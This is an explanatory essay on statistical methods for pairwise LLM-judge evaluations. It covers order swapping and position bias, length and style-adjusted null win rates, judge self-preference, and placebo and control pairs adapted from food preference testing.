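Suppose an evaluator judges 500 prompts in both orders and gets 1,000 verdicts. The binomial test treats these verdicts as independent, but they aren't, because each prompt contributes two verdicts on the same pair of answers. Large quality gaps make the two verdicts agree more often than independent coin tosses would, because a much better answer will probably win in both orders. Strong position bias makes them agree less often when the answers are close, because the candidate will probably win in one order and lose in the other.

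The solution is to treat each prompt as one observation. The candidate either wins in both orders, loses in both or splits them. A split tells us nothing about which model is better, so the test compares the other two counts:

z = (wins both − loses both) / √(wins both + loses both)

This is the sign test again, with splits treated as ties. In each of the three cases below, the candidate wins 530 of 1,000 verdicts, but the wins are distributed differently across prompts.

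| Wins both | Loses both | Split | Win rate | p-value from 1,000 verdicts | p-value from 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 110 | 250 | 53% | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 200 | 170 | 130 | 53% | 0.058 | 0.12 |
| 75 | 45 | 380 | 53% | 0.058 | 0.006 |

The test on verdicts gives the same answer each time because it uses only the total. It is right in the first row, where exactly half the prompts are split, as they would be on average if both verdicts were independent coin tosses. In the second row, fewer prompts are split, so the total varies more from one set of prompts to another than the test assumes. With that share of splits, it would reject a true null hypothesis about 11% of the time instead of 5%. In the third row, splits are so common that the total can hardly vary. There, the test on verdicts would reject a true null only about 0.5% of the time, and it misses a clear result. (Exact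 binomial tests on the prompts give slightly larger p-values of 0.067, 0.13 and 0.008, with the same pattern.)

If the judge can also return ties, or sees each order several times, the evaluator can average all the verdicts on a prompt into a score between 0 and 1. A win in one order and a tie in the other, for example, gives 0.75. The test becomes

z = Σ(score − ½) / √Σ(score − ½)²

where the sums run over prompts. With only wins, losses and splits, it reduces to the formula above.

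Chess engine developers already play each opening twice with colors reversed and analyze the pair of games as a unit. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) do something similar with debates between language models. When the models take turns to speak, each pair debates a question twice, with a different model opening each time. A model can win 2–0, draw 1–1 or lose 0–2. The researchers drop the draws and run an exact binomial test on the rest.

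Many evaluators record an inconsistent verdict as a tie, a rule that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. If a tie counts as half a win, the resulting win rate is identical to the average over both orders. Dropping the splits gives a different figure. In the three cases above, the candidate's share of the consistent prompts is 56.0%, 54.1% and 62.5%. These shares have one attractive property. If the quality difference d is the same on every prompt, and each verdict has its own independent noise, then

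P(wins both) / P(loses both) = e^(2d)

A candidate with a quality advantage of 0.5 wins about 73% of consistent prompts whether the position effect is 0 or 2. The position effect therefore doesn't pull this share towards 50%, but the share isn't comparable with an ordinary win rate, which would be 62% for the same candidate and an unbiased judge. A report that gives 73% without mentioning the discarded prompts will make the candidate look much stronger than it is.

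The discarded prompts can still show whether the judge has a position bias. If it has none, it should pick the answer shown first both times about as often as it picks the answer shown second both times. Suppose that, of the 380 splits in the last row, the judge picked the first answer both times in 230 and the second both times in 150. The same sign test gives z = 80 / √380 = 4.1, which is strong evidence of a bias towards the first answer.

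The share of splits also shows whether judging both orders is worth the money. The alternative is to judge each prompt once, in random order, and spend the remaining calls on new prompts. When the win rate is near 50%, a second verdict on the same prompt reduces the uncertainty more than a verdict on a new prompt only if more than half of the prompts split. For example, with a quality advantage of 0.5 on every prompt and a position effect of 2, about 77% would split. Ninety percent power would then take roughly 930 verdicts in random order, but only about 400 with both orders (200 prompts judged twice). If fewer than half split, new prompts are the better use of money, provided that writing them and generating the answers costs little. The null is 50% either way, so the choice affects only precision.

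### Where swapping was not enough

Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) report in *PSYCHEPASS* that swapping the order did not solve position bias in a tournament between 12 models acting as counselors. Each model held long sessions with 100 simulated clients. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, compared transcripts from two models at a time and saw every pair in both orders. Across all comparisons, the transcript shown first won 56.8% and the one shown second won 37.5%. They then cut the transcripts into stages and interleaved them, so that the judge read stage one from A and then B, stage two from B and then A, and so on. This narrowed the split to 47.4% against 46.0%.

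The figures show that the judge still favored the first position in individual comparisons, which swapping can't change, but not that the tournament was unfair to any model. Every model appeared in both positions equally often, so the null value for two equally good models was still 50%. The bias probably had little effect on win rates, too. The first position won about 60% of the comparisons that had a winner, and a position effect of that size would reduce a true 62.2% win rate only to about 61.8%. The bias may have been stronger between closely matched models, since large gaps in ability mask it, and interleaving is a sensible precaution for long transcripts. But these totals don't justify Chen and colleagues' claim that the results from swapping alone are unreliable.

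Debates are harder to handle, because the order changes what the models write. In the turn-by-turn debates that Carro and colleagues ran, the second speaker had read the first speaker's latest argument and also had the last word. An evaluator can't print the speeches in the opposite order, because the replies would come before the arguments they answer. The researchers instead ran a new debate with the other model opening. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would be expected to win 145 of the 290 debates between each pair of models. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won far more. Judge bias may explain some of this, but the second speaker may also have argued better because it had more to respond to.

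Alternating the opener gives both models the same number of turns in the stronger role, which removes that advantage from the comparison. It does not guarantee a null value of 50% in this experiment, because the opening model could choose which side to argue. When two models chose opposite sides, each argued the same side in both debates, so a model with the easier side had it both times. A complete design would rotate speaking order and sides separately, which takes four debates per question.

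The most important limit, which also applies to ordinary comparisons, is that swapping cancels only biases that favor the other answer when the order is reversed. A preference for length, formatting or tone favors the same answer in both orders. Before they equalized the lengths of the summaries, Zarei and colleagues found that the longer one won about 74% of decided pairs, even though the judges saw every pair in both orders. The winning summaries were only 13 or 14 words longer than the losing ones on average. When every summary had to be about a tenth as long as its article, the longer one won 57%. Order didn't cause the original advantage, though some of it may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more of the article.

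In the running example, a length effect of 0.24 raised the null value to 56%. Suppose the judge also has a position effect of 0.54, and the evaluator averages both orders. If the two models were equally good, the candidate would win 68.6% of the time when shown first and 42.5% when shown second, for an average of 55.6%. This average is the null value, so a win rate of 56% is no evidence that the candidate is better.

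## What is the right null when one model writes longer or more formatted answers?

The right null value is the win rate a model would get from the judge if the two models were equally good but their answers still differed as much in length and formatting. Depending on the judge, it can be close to 50% or above 80%. Evaluators usually estimate it with a regression, which can adjust for length and formatting but does not distinguish padding from useful detail.

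### How strongly judges favor length and formatting

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026; not the paper by Shi and colleagues with the same main title) measured five judges' preferences for length and formatting. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated pairs of answers to 50 questions, with the same content in each pair, so the correct verdict was always a tie. In the style pairs, one answer used markdown (headers, lists and bold text) and the other was plain prose. In the length pairs, a base answer averaging 64 words was paired with an expanded version averaging 178 words that elaborated but added no new facts. The position pairs showed the same answer twice.

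Soumik gives each judge a score for each bias:

b = P(judge prefers the formatted, longer or first answer) − P(judge prefers the other)

A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that the judge always picks the formatted, longer or first answer. The three possible verdicts have probabilities that add up to 1, so counting ties as half a win turns the score into a null value:

null value = (1 + b) / 2

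| Judge | Style score | Null value, formatted answer | Length score | Null value, longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 88% | +0.40 | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 86% | +0.24 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 84% | −0.12 | 44% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 70% | +0.44 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 55% | −0.04 | 48% |

The length scores are rough because each comes from only 50 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 means it preferred the shorter answer just six more times than the longer one. That difference could easily be chance unless nearly all its other verdicts were ties. The longer answer also came first in 34 of the 50 pairs. If a judge picked the first of two equal answers 63% of the time, the average in Mazur's benchmark, that imbalance alone would add about 0.09 to its length score.

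The position scores were all 0.04 or less, which puts the null at 52% or lower. This doesn't contradict the much larger position effects other researchers have found, because a judge can easily call a tie when the two answers are identical. Soumik also ran the judges on 400 pairs of real answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. The share of ties rose from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o, so order or noise still changed some verdicts when the answers differed.

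All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so these null values should not be applied to newer judges. The values are also extreme, because one answer in every style pair used markdown and the other used none. If the candidate alone uses markdown on a share q of the prompts, and the two models format their answers alike on the rest, the null value for equally good models is 50% + q × b/2. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, a q of 16% is enough to raise the null value to 56%, the win rate in the running example.

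The right null also depends on the subject of the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the markdown version every time on math and factual questions but had no net preference on creative writing, so its null value ranged from 50% to 100% within one set of questions. (Each figure comes from only 20 verdicts.) Changing the judge's instructions also moved the scores, sometimes away from zero. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, Claude Sonnet 4's style score fell from 0.68 to 0.49, but GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to +0.26.

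A preference for markdown is a bias only if it exceeds what the formatting is worth to readers. For 30 of the style pairs, Soumik and a volunteer each picked the answer they would rather read and use. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the judges and 53% for GPT-4o. The 73% is for Llama 3.3-70B and understates the gap, because that model rated about a quarter of the pairs as ties. Counting each tie as half a win raises its figure to 85%.

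This study was very small, with a margin of error of about 13 points on the 57%. One of the two readers was the paper's author, and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The results are decent evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 97%, favors markdown more than these readers did, but little evidence of how much readers in general favor it.

### Estimating the null by regression

Regression control estimates the judge's taste for length from the comparison itself, without special pairs. It uses the additive logit model from earlier, with a term for each feature that the evaluator wants to hold equal:

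1. For every prompt, record the verdict and the difference in length (or headers, lists or bold text) between the two answers.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the verdict from a constant, which stands for the quality difference, and the recorded differences.
3. Set the recorded differences to zero and predict the win rate again. This is the adjusted win rate, and its null value is 50%.

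The evaluator can instead keep the real differences in length and set the constant to zero. The average prediction is then the null value for the raw win rate. Both versions use the same fitted model, so they should lead to the same conclusion.

Suppose that in the running example the candidate's answer is longer on 800 prompts and shorter on 200, always by a similar proportion.

| | Comparisons | Wins | Win rate | Logit |
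|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate longer | 800 | 464 | 58% | 0.323 |
| Candidate shorter | 200 | 96 | 48% | −0.080 |
| All | 1,000 | 560 | 56% | 0.241 |

Half the sum of the logits in the first two rows gives a quality difference of 0.121, and half their difference gives a length effect of 0.201. If the answers were equally long, the candidate would win 1 / (1 + e^(−0.121)) = 53.0% of the time. If the models were equally good, it would win 55.0% of the comparisons where its answer was longer and 45.0% of the others. The null value for the raw win rate is therefore 0.8 × 55.0% + 0.2 × 45.0% = 53.0%. Three points of the candidate's six-point lead over 50% are associated with length, which leaves a three-point lead over the null value.

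The remaining three points are not statistically significant. The quality difference has a standard error of 0.079, which gives z = 1.53 and p = 0.13. The test at the start compared the same 560 wins with a null of 53% and gave p = 0.057, when 53% was a known number. Here 53% is an estimate, and a test that ignores its error will reject a true null too often.

The precision depends on how often the model that usually writes longer answers writes the shorter one. If the candidate's answers had been longer on 950 prompts and shorter on 50, the standard error would have been more than 80% larger. If they had been longer by the same proportion on every prompt, the evaluator would have had to estimate the length effect from other models' answers.

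### From AlpacaEval to Arena

Dubois and colleagues brought this method to language model judges in 2024, to answer a specific question: what would a model's win rate be if its answers were as long as the reference's? Their formula for the candidate c and the reference r on prompt x is

logit P(c wins) = (θ_c − θ_r) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_c − ψ_r) × γ_x

The first term is the overall difference between the models. In the second term, ΔL is the candidate's length minus the reference's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the length effect. The tanh function flattens out at −1 and 1, so an answer that is ten standard deviations longer has hardly more effect than one that is two standard deviations longer. The third term accounts for prompts that are hard for the reference (γ_x), which makes the other estimates more precise. Removing the second term and averaging the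 predicted probabilities over all 805 prompts gives the length-controlled win rate.

Dubois and colleagues estimate γ_x once from all the models, then fit the other parameters separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard leaves the old scores unchanged.

The correction removed most of the effect of telling a model to write more or less. The reference model's win rate against its own standard answers had ranged from 22.9% with concise instructions to 64.3% with detailed ones. After the correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also reversed some comparisons. Snorkel's fine-tuned Mistral model, whose answers were nearly twice as long as Claude 3 Opus's, had a raw win rate of 34.9% against the reference, compared with 29.0% for Claude 3 Opus. After the correction, Claude 3 Opus led by 40.4% to 30.0%.

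As validation, Dubois and colleagues report that the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The human votes behind that ranking also reflect any preference the voters had for longer answers, so the closer match shows that the corrected judge ranked models more as people did, but not that it isolated quality.

LMSYS adapted the method to those human votes later in 2024. The main statistical change was to fit one length effect for all models instead of a separate one for each, as AlpacaEval does. The shared effect can be estimated even if one model always writes long answers, because comparisons involving other models provide the needed differences in length. This approach assumes that extra length has the same effect for every model.

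Length affected these votes far more than formatting did. The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with more lists tend to be longer. An evaluator who controls only for formatting will therefore mistake some of the length effect for a formatting effect. The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

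The website, now called Arena, has shown style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, who use the same method. In their ratings, a 100-point gap means that the higher-rated model should win 64% of votes when the two answers have the same style. The model that GPT-6 Astra trained leads NVIDIA's by 7 points, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of just 51%.

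Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These votes favored the model on the left and any model from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias. In August 2025, about three weeks after launching a leaderboard for models with web search, Arena reported that style had different effects there and made ratings without style control the default while it studied those effects. A length effect estimated from one kind of task may therefore give the wrong null for another.

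### When length is part of the quality

The main objection to this kind of control is that longer answers are often better because they contain more. If so, setting the length difference to zero removes credit that the candidate earned. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* makes the objection concrete by splitting the win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer. The paper finds that length affects verdicts through information mass.

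Soumik used another 25 pairs to test whether judges prefer a longer answer when it is better. Each pair compared a thorough answer, averaging 485 words, with the same answer cut off at about 40% of its length. The judges preferred the full answer 88% to 100% of the time. A judge that always picked the longer answer would also score 100%, so this result is informative only alongside the padded pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the clearest contrast, preferring the full answer in every truncation pair but not favoring padded answers over short ones. Llama 3.3-70B separated the two cases much less sharply, preferring the full answer 88% of the time and the padded answer 72% of the time. Cutting an answer short is also a crude way to make it worse, and a judge that notices a missing ending may still overlook subtler omissions.

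The pairs show that regression on length can't separate padding from useful detail. Arena measures the length difference as a share of the two answers' combined length, and by that measure the average difference is 0.47 for the padded pairs and 0.45 for the truncated ones. The regression therefore has to predict nearly the same length effect for both sets, although the extra words were filler in one and most of the answer in the other. It estimates an average over the padding and the useful detail in the data. That average sets the null too high for a model whose extra words are mostly useful and too low for a model that pads.

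LMSYS acknowledges the problem, giving the example of a reasoning question where a worked explanation makes the answer both longer and better. Dubois and colleagues found that someone could exploit it. They took GPT-4 answers and cut each to a few characters unless it was much better than the rest and about as long as the reference's. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Because the terrible answers were also the short ones, the regression attributed the losses to length and gave a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. Penalizing large length effects reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

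Formatting raises the same difficulty. The judges' preference for markdown was generally stronger on technical and factual questions than on creative writing, and Soumik suggests that this stronger preference may partly reflect a real gain in readability. Soumik still recommends putting both answers into the same format before judging. This simplifies the null because the judge can no longer react to differences in formatting, but it also removes any benefit that a good table or list gave the reader.

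Length control does not measure quality in general. Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation that their method assumes the evaluator wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long. This comparison is reasonable if the developer can easily ask for shorter answers, but less so if the extra length adds content.

An evaluator who can't tell how much of the length effect reflects better answers and how much is judge bias can still put bounds on the null. In the worked example, the null win rate is 50% if the whole effect is merit and 53% if it is all bias. The candidate's lead is highly significant against 50% but not significant against 53%, so the claim that it is better depends on how useful its extra words are. Checking that would require reading the answers or comparing the judge's verdicts with people's.

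### Do stable rankings protect a close comparison?

Some recent evidence suggests that these biases matter less than people fear. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) took five benchmarks with known answers, including graduate-level science questions and school math. They removed the multiple-choice options and ranked 10 to 27 models on each benchmark by pairwise comparison. The judge did not see the correct answers and picked the response it was more confident was right. On four of the benchmarks, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were ordered differently than they were by accuracy. On the fifth, SimpleQA, where the main judge could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself, the figure was 20%.

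Remeli and Hardt then added terms to the regression for length, headers, bold text, lists and whether an answer came from the judge's own model family, and the rankings barely changed. This is good evidence that a biased judge can still rank a wide range of models sensibly, at least when the task has right answers. A bias that shifts win rates by five points will rarely reverse the order of two models that are thirty points apart.

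A test of whether two models differ is much more vulnerable to judge bias, because it depends on the win rate itself. Remeli and Hardt say that biases may affect absolute numbers even when rankings hold. In an early example, Dubois and colleagues had three judges compare the same models against GPT-4 Turbo. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, but Mistral Large's win rate was 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo and 45.5% with Mistral Large itself.

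The design also left out most of the close comparisons. Whenever two models were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, Remeli and Hardt dropped one, which removed 22% of the models on average. When they put the dropped models back for the math benchmark GSM8K, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. With 41 models in that larger set, a correlation of 0.82 means that about 74 of the 820 pairs were in the wrong order. Most of these were probably close pairs, although some of the disorder must come from noise in the accuracy scores.

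Another experiment by Remeli and Hardt shows why close pairs are vulnerable. In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the verdict. They took 500 pairs and added "echo" to one answer, meaning the text kept repeating itself after the final answer. With o3 as the judge, answer A won 65% of the time before any echo was added, 29% with echo added to A, and 81% with echo added to B. The gap between those last two win rates is 52 points. In the 108 pairs where exactly one answer was correct, the gap was 7 points, with a 95% interval from −6 to 21 points, so a moderate effect is still possible there.

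When two models are equally accurate, the prompts that only one of them answers correctly split about evenly between them. The win rate then depends on the other prompts, where the judge relies on style and similar cues. Suppose these make up 58% of all prompts, and the judge picks the candidate on 60% of them because of its style. The null value is then 0.42 × 50% + 0.58 × 60% = 55.8%. This 5.8-point shift from 50% would hardly change a ranking of 20 very different models, but it could explain the whole result in the running example.

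Rankings can change on open-ended tasks too. Besides the changes on Chatbot Arena, controlling for length moved one version of GPT-4 up 20 places on AlpacaEval.

### When the judge wrote one of the answers

A judge may also favor or disfavor its own answers, which researchers call self-preference. A high win rate for the judge's own answers doesn't prove self-preference, since those answers may be better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate self-preference by using pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers of 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts on a ten-point scale. A pair counted as equal if the answers' average scores differed by 0.25 or less. In a check on deliberately hard cases, this rule matched human experts' judgments on 79.8% of pairs.

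Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often each model chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they had the same model judge pairs of equally good answers from two other models, and counted how often it chose a designated one both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a self-preference of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored other models' answers, choosing its own in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, for a self-preference of −0.229. Of the 17 models with a significant result, eight favored themselves and nine favored others.

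The baseline here is an estimated null. It is below 50% because when a judge's choice changes with the order of the answers, neither answer is chosen both times. If this happens equally often on pairs that include the judge's own answers and on other pairs, the null for an ordinary win rate, averaged over both orders, is 50% plus the self-preference. That is about 81% for LongCat-Flash-Chat judging its own answers and 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging its own.

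Subtracting the baseline doesn't fully remove a judge's general preferences for length and style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The baseline counts each pair of other models twice, once with each model's answer as the designated one, so a preference for long answers cancels out of it. But if the judge writes longer answers than the other models, that preference still raises its own win rate. Some of the measured self-preference may therefore be a preference for a style that the judge shares. The null moves by the same amount whether the cause is shared style or self-recognition, but style terms in the regression would correct only for shared style. Using a judge from outside both models' families avoids the most obvious risk, although that judge will have preferences of its own.

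### Scoring answers one at a time

Evaluators could instead have the judge score each answer separately, then compare the average scores. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favored wordy answers and an authoritative tone more strongly in pairwise comparison than in separate scoring. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast for models that judge recorded speech. When two clips expressed the same meaning, five pairwise judges preferred the one with richer wording 71% of the time on average, compared with 55% for human listeners. The richer clip had no consistent advantage when the clips were scored separately.

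Pairwise comparison may reveal more bias than separate scoring partly because a small difference in average scores can produce a large difference in win rates. Suppose formatting adds 0.2 points to an answer's score on a ten-point scale, and the difference between two equally good answers otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A gap of 0.2 in the average scores looks negligible, but the formatted answer would win 69% of direct comparisons. A real difference in quality of the same size would have the same effect, so pairwise comparison is more sensitive to both quality and bias. Huo and colleagues say that separate scores often hide the biases. One of their judges preferred the louder of two otherwise identical clips but gave both the same score when rating them separately.

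Separate scoring isn't always the most accurate or least biased method either. Jeong and colleagues propose a hybrid, PRePair, in which the judge reasons about each answer on its own before comparing them. It did better than separate scoring on MT-Bench, a standard set of chat questions. Yang and colleagues replaced separate scoring with forced choices between the two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding. They report that self-preference fell by 31.5% on average among the models with the largest biases. But they changed the format and broke the judgment into parts at the same time, so it's unclear which change helped.

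When the judge scores each answer separately, the usual null hypothesis is that the average difference in scores is zero. This assumes the judge gives equally good answers equal scores. If the judge adds 0.2 points for formatting and only the candidate formats its answers, the null difference should be 0.2 points.

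## Can pairs of equal answers show where the null lies?

They can, but only if the two answers in each pair differ in the same way as the two models' answers do. An evaluator can build pairs with equal content, one answer in the candidate's style and one in the reference's. The share of pairs in which the judge picks the candidate's style estimates the null value. Two copies of one answer are much easier to produce, but they can't reveal a preference for length or formatting. A judge that calls every pair of copies a tie may still have strong preferences between answers that are similar but not identical.

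### Placebo pairs in taste tests

Food researchers met this problem first. To test a new recipe, they serve customers the old product and the new one and ask which they prefer, often with "no preference" as a third choice. In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) gave more than 2,000 people two samples of the same product. When the product was potato chips and the form had one "no preference" box, only about 30% of people ticked it, and the rest said they preferred one of the samples.

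In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) served people "placebo" pairs of identical chips, orange juices or cookies, along with pairs that differed. A majority of people reported a preference within the placebo pairs. Kim and colleagues attribute this to hidden demands in the test, because a person who is given two samples and asked which is better may assume that they differ. Comparing responses to the real and placebo pairs separates real preference from the effect of those demands.

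A significance test requires an estimate of how people would answer if they had no preference, and Jeon and colleagues proposed taking it from identical pairs. If 30% choose "no preference" for these pairs and the serving order is balanced, the expected split for two equally liked products is 35–30–35. But the split depends on the answer options and on who is asked. Offering two or three "no preference" options raised their combined share to as much as 60%, and Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans. For the same reason, an evaluator who changes the judge or rewrites its instructions should run the identical pairs again.

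In 2012 Daniel and John Ennis named the expected share of preferences between identical products the "identicality norm" and noted that it can vary by product category. Comparing results with this norm can reveal differences that don't show up in the win rate. Suppose a judge calls 300 of 1,000 control pairs ties and splits the rest 350–350, but calls only 100 of 1,000 real pairs ties and splits the rest 450–450. The win rate is 50% both times, yet the drop in ties is far too large to be chance. The likely explanation is that each model is clearly better on some prompts, just as a food company would suspect that it had two groups of customers with opposite tastes. This reading assumes that the answers in a control pair differ in wording and style as much as those in a real pair.

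Researchers have to estimate the norm from a sample. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, both Ennises and colleagues (2014) found that the test the Ennises had proposed rejects true null hypotheses too often unless the norm comes from a very large sample. They compared five chi-squared tests and identified two that work well at ordinary sample sizes.

### When the null value is itself an estimate

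The same mistake is easy to make with language models. Suppose an evaluator takes 1,000 answers and writes each one out twice, in the candidate's format and in the reference's. The judge picks the candidate's format 525 times. In the real comparison, the candidate wins 560 times out of 1,000. Treating 52.5% as the exact null value gives

z = (0.56 − 0.525) / √(0.525 × 0.475 / 1,000) = 2.22

and a p-value of about 0.03. But the 525 is as noisy as the 560. The right test compares two estimated rates:

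z = (p₁ − p₀) / √[p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)]

Here p₁ and p₀ are the win rates in the real and control pairs, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of pairs, and p̄ is the pooled win rate, 54.25%. This gives z = 1.57 and a p-value of about 0.12, so the candidate's lead over the control pairs is no longer significant.

The number of control pairs makes a large difference. In each row below, the control pairs give 52.5% and the real comparison gives 560 wins in 1,000. The last column shows how often a test would reject a true null if the evaluator treated the control result as exact.

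| Control pairs | z, allowing for uncertainty | p-value | False positive rate if treated as exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 2.22 | 0.027 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 2.11 | 0.035 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1.57 | 0.12 | 17% |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 42% |

A pilot with 200 control pairs is therefore a poor source for a null value, although it can show that a judge is badly biased. For a fixed total number of judgments, the test is most precise when half of them are on control pairs. Even then, an evaluator needs 2,000 real pairs and 2,000 control pairs to match the precision of a test with 1,000 real pairs and a known null. The evaluator can reuse the control pairs for later candidates with the same style, but any error in the shared null then shifts all the results in the same direction.

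Using the same prompts for both sets and testing the per-prompt differences can recover some precision, as it does when two candidates share a reference.

*A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015) analyzes placebo and real pairs in a single model. Each sample leaves an impression that varies from one tasting to the next. The average difference between two products' impressions is d′, and people report no preference when the two impressions differ by less than a threshold, τ. In a placebo pair d′ is zero, so the answers depend only on τ. If 30% report no preference there, τ is about 0.54 standard deviations of a single impression. A d′ of 0.3 would then change the expected split from 35–30–35 to 43–29–28, where the middle figure is the percentage with no preference. When both sets of pairs are fitted together, the uncertainty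 in the estimate of d′ includes the uncertainty about τ. The two parameters describe a general readiness to name a favorite, so a judge's liking for one model's style would require a third parameter.

Researchers can also drop everyone who names a favorite in the placebo pair. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) warn in *Paired Preference Tests* that this greatly reduces the sample. The method is even less useful with language models, since most evaluations have only one judge and dropping it would leave none.

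### Why identical copies are too easy

Judge models handle identical pairs better than people do. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call a judge's preference between two exact copies "dark current", after the signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. In their first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 each made 40 comparisons between identical, non-blank answers, with a tie allowed. All three returned a tie every time.

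The judges then compared answers that met the same checklist requirements but were worded differently. The test used 60 pairs across ten tasks, each with five requirements. The answers in a pair differed in length by at most five words. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, for 120 calls per judge.

| Judge | Calls with a preference | Pairs where the same answer won twice | Pairs where the same position won twice | Pairs with one preference and one tie |
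|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 2 | 58 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99% | 27 | 32 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26% | 0 | 5 | 21 |

Llama's preferences were almost entirely about position, so judging both orders would cancel them. The 27 pairs on which Qwen2.5-14B picked the same answer in both orders matter more. The null value for a model would be above 70% if all 27 had favored its style, and about 50% if they had split evenly. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because the two wordings did not represent two models. Also, two answers that meet the same checklist aren't necessarily equal in every respect, and some of the 27 winners may have been clearer.

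All three judges would have passed a test with exact copies, because they can see that two copies match without judging quality. Other work shows the same gap between identical and slightly different texts. Soumik's judges showed almost no position bias on identical answers, while the judges in Mazur's benchmark often flipped on lightly edited stories.

Usami and colleagues then tested more copies, using 102 answers from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that labels answers as better or worse. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B each judged all 102 pairs of copies twice, once under neutral instructions and once under strict ones that allowed a preference only for a material advantage. Neither judge ever stated a preference, but the true preference rate could still be above zero. If it were 2.9%, 102 ties in a row would occur 5% of the time, so 2.9% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. For 40 independent pairs,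 the bound would be 7.2%. In the same test, gpt-oss-120b preferred one copy in two of the 102 pairs under neutral instructions, for an upper bound of 6.0%. Qwen3.5-35B had no preferences on a separate set of 485 pairs, for an upper bound of 0.6%.

Blank answers can make a judge seem to state preferences between identical real answers when it doesn't. Llama-3.1-8B stated a preference in all 40 comparisons between two empty answers and in all 40 between two answers made of spaces, but in none of the 40 between identical copies of ordinary text. An earlier version of the paper pooled all three sets and reported preferences in 80 of 120 calls, or 67%. Blank answers are useful for showing how a judge handles broken input, but they don't belong in an estimate of the null for real answers.

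Judges sometimes succeed on answers that differ only in wording. Usami and colleagues also wrote 96 pairs of short programs that looked different but gave the same output on every input in a defined range. Three newer judges called every pair a tie in both orders. These judges were told to consider only correctness and ignore style and length, and the programs were simple enough to check. A judge of overall helpfulness has no such clear test. Even with code, showing a third program that was not allowed to win cut Qwen3.8's ties from 100% to 86% in a smaller set of 32 pairs under neutral instructions.

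### What each kind of control pair can reveal

| Control pair | Position bias | Length and style bias | Self-preference | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Only if the judge doesn't call a tie | No | No | The judge can see that the answers match |
| Two samples from one model | Yes | No | No | Both answers have the same habits |
| Same content, restyled | Yes | Yes, for the styles included | Not reliably | Restyling can change the quality |
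| Two models' answers, independently rated as equal | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the judge wrote one of them | The ratings are noisy |

Two samples from one model come from identical behavior, so the null win rate is 50% when their order is randomized. Such pairs can't show where a null other than 50% lies, but they are a good check on the procedure. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) sampled an unmodified model twice on 220 prompts and had a judge score each answer separately on a seven-point scale. The second sample averaged 0.05 points lower than the first, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08. A clear difference would have pointed to a fault in the experiment.

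The check can also cover software. Kaplan added answers from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large one accepts or rejects each piece. With the standard acceptance rule, the output has the same distribution as the large model's own, apart from rounding. During development, this control exposed two defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

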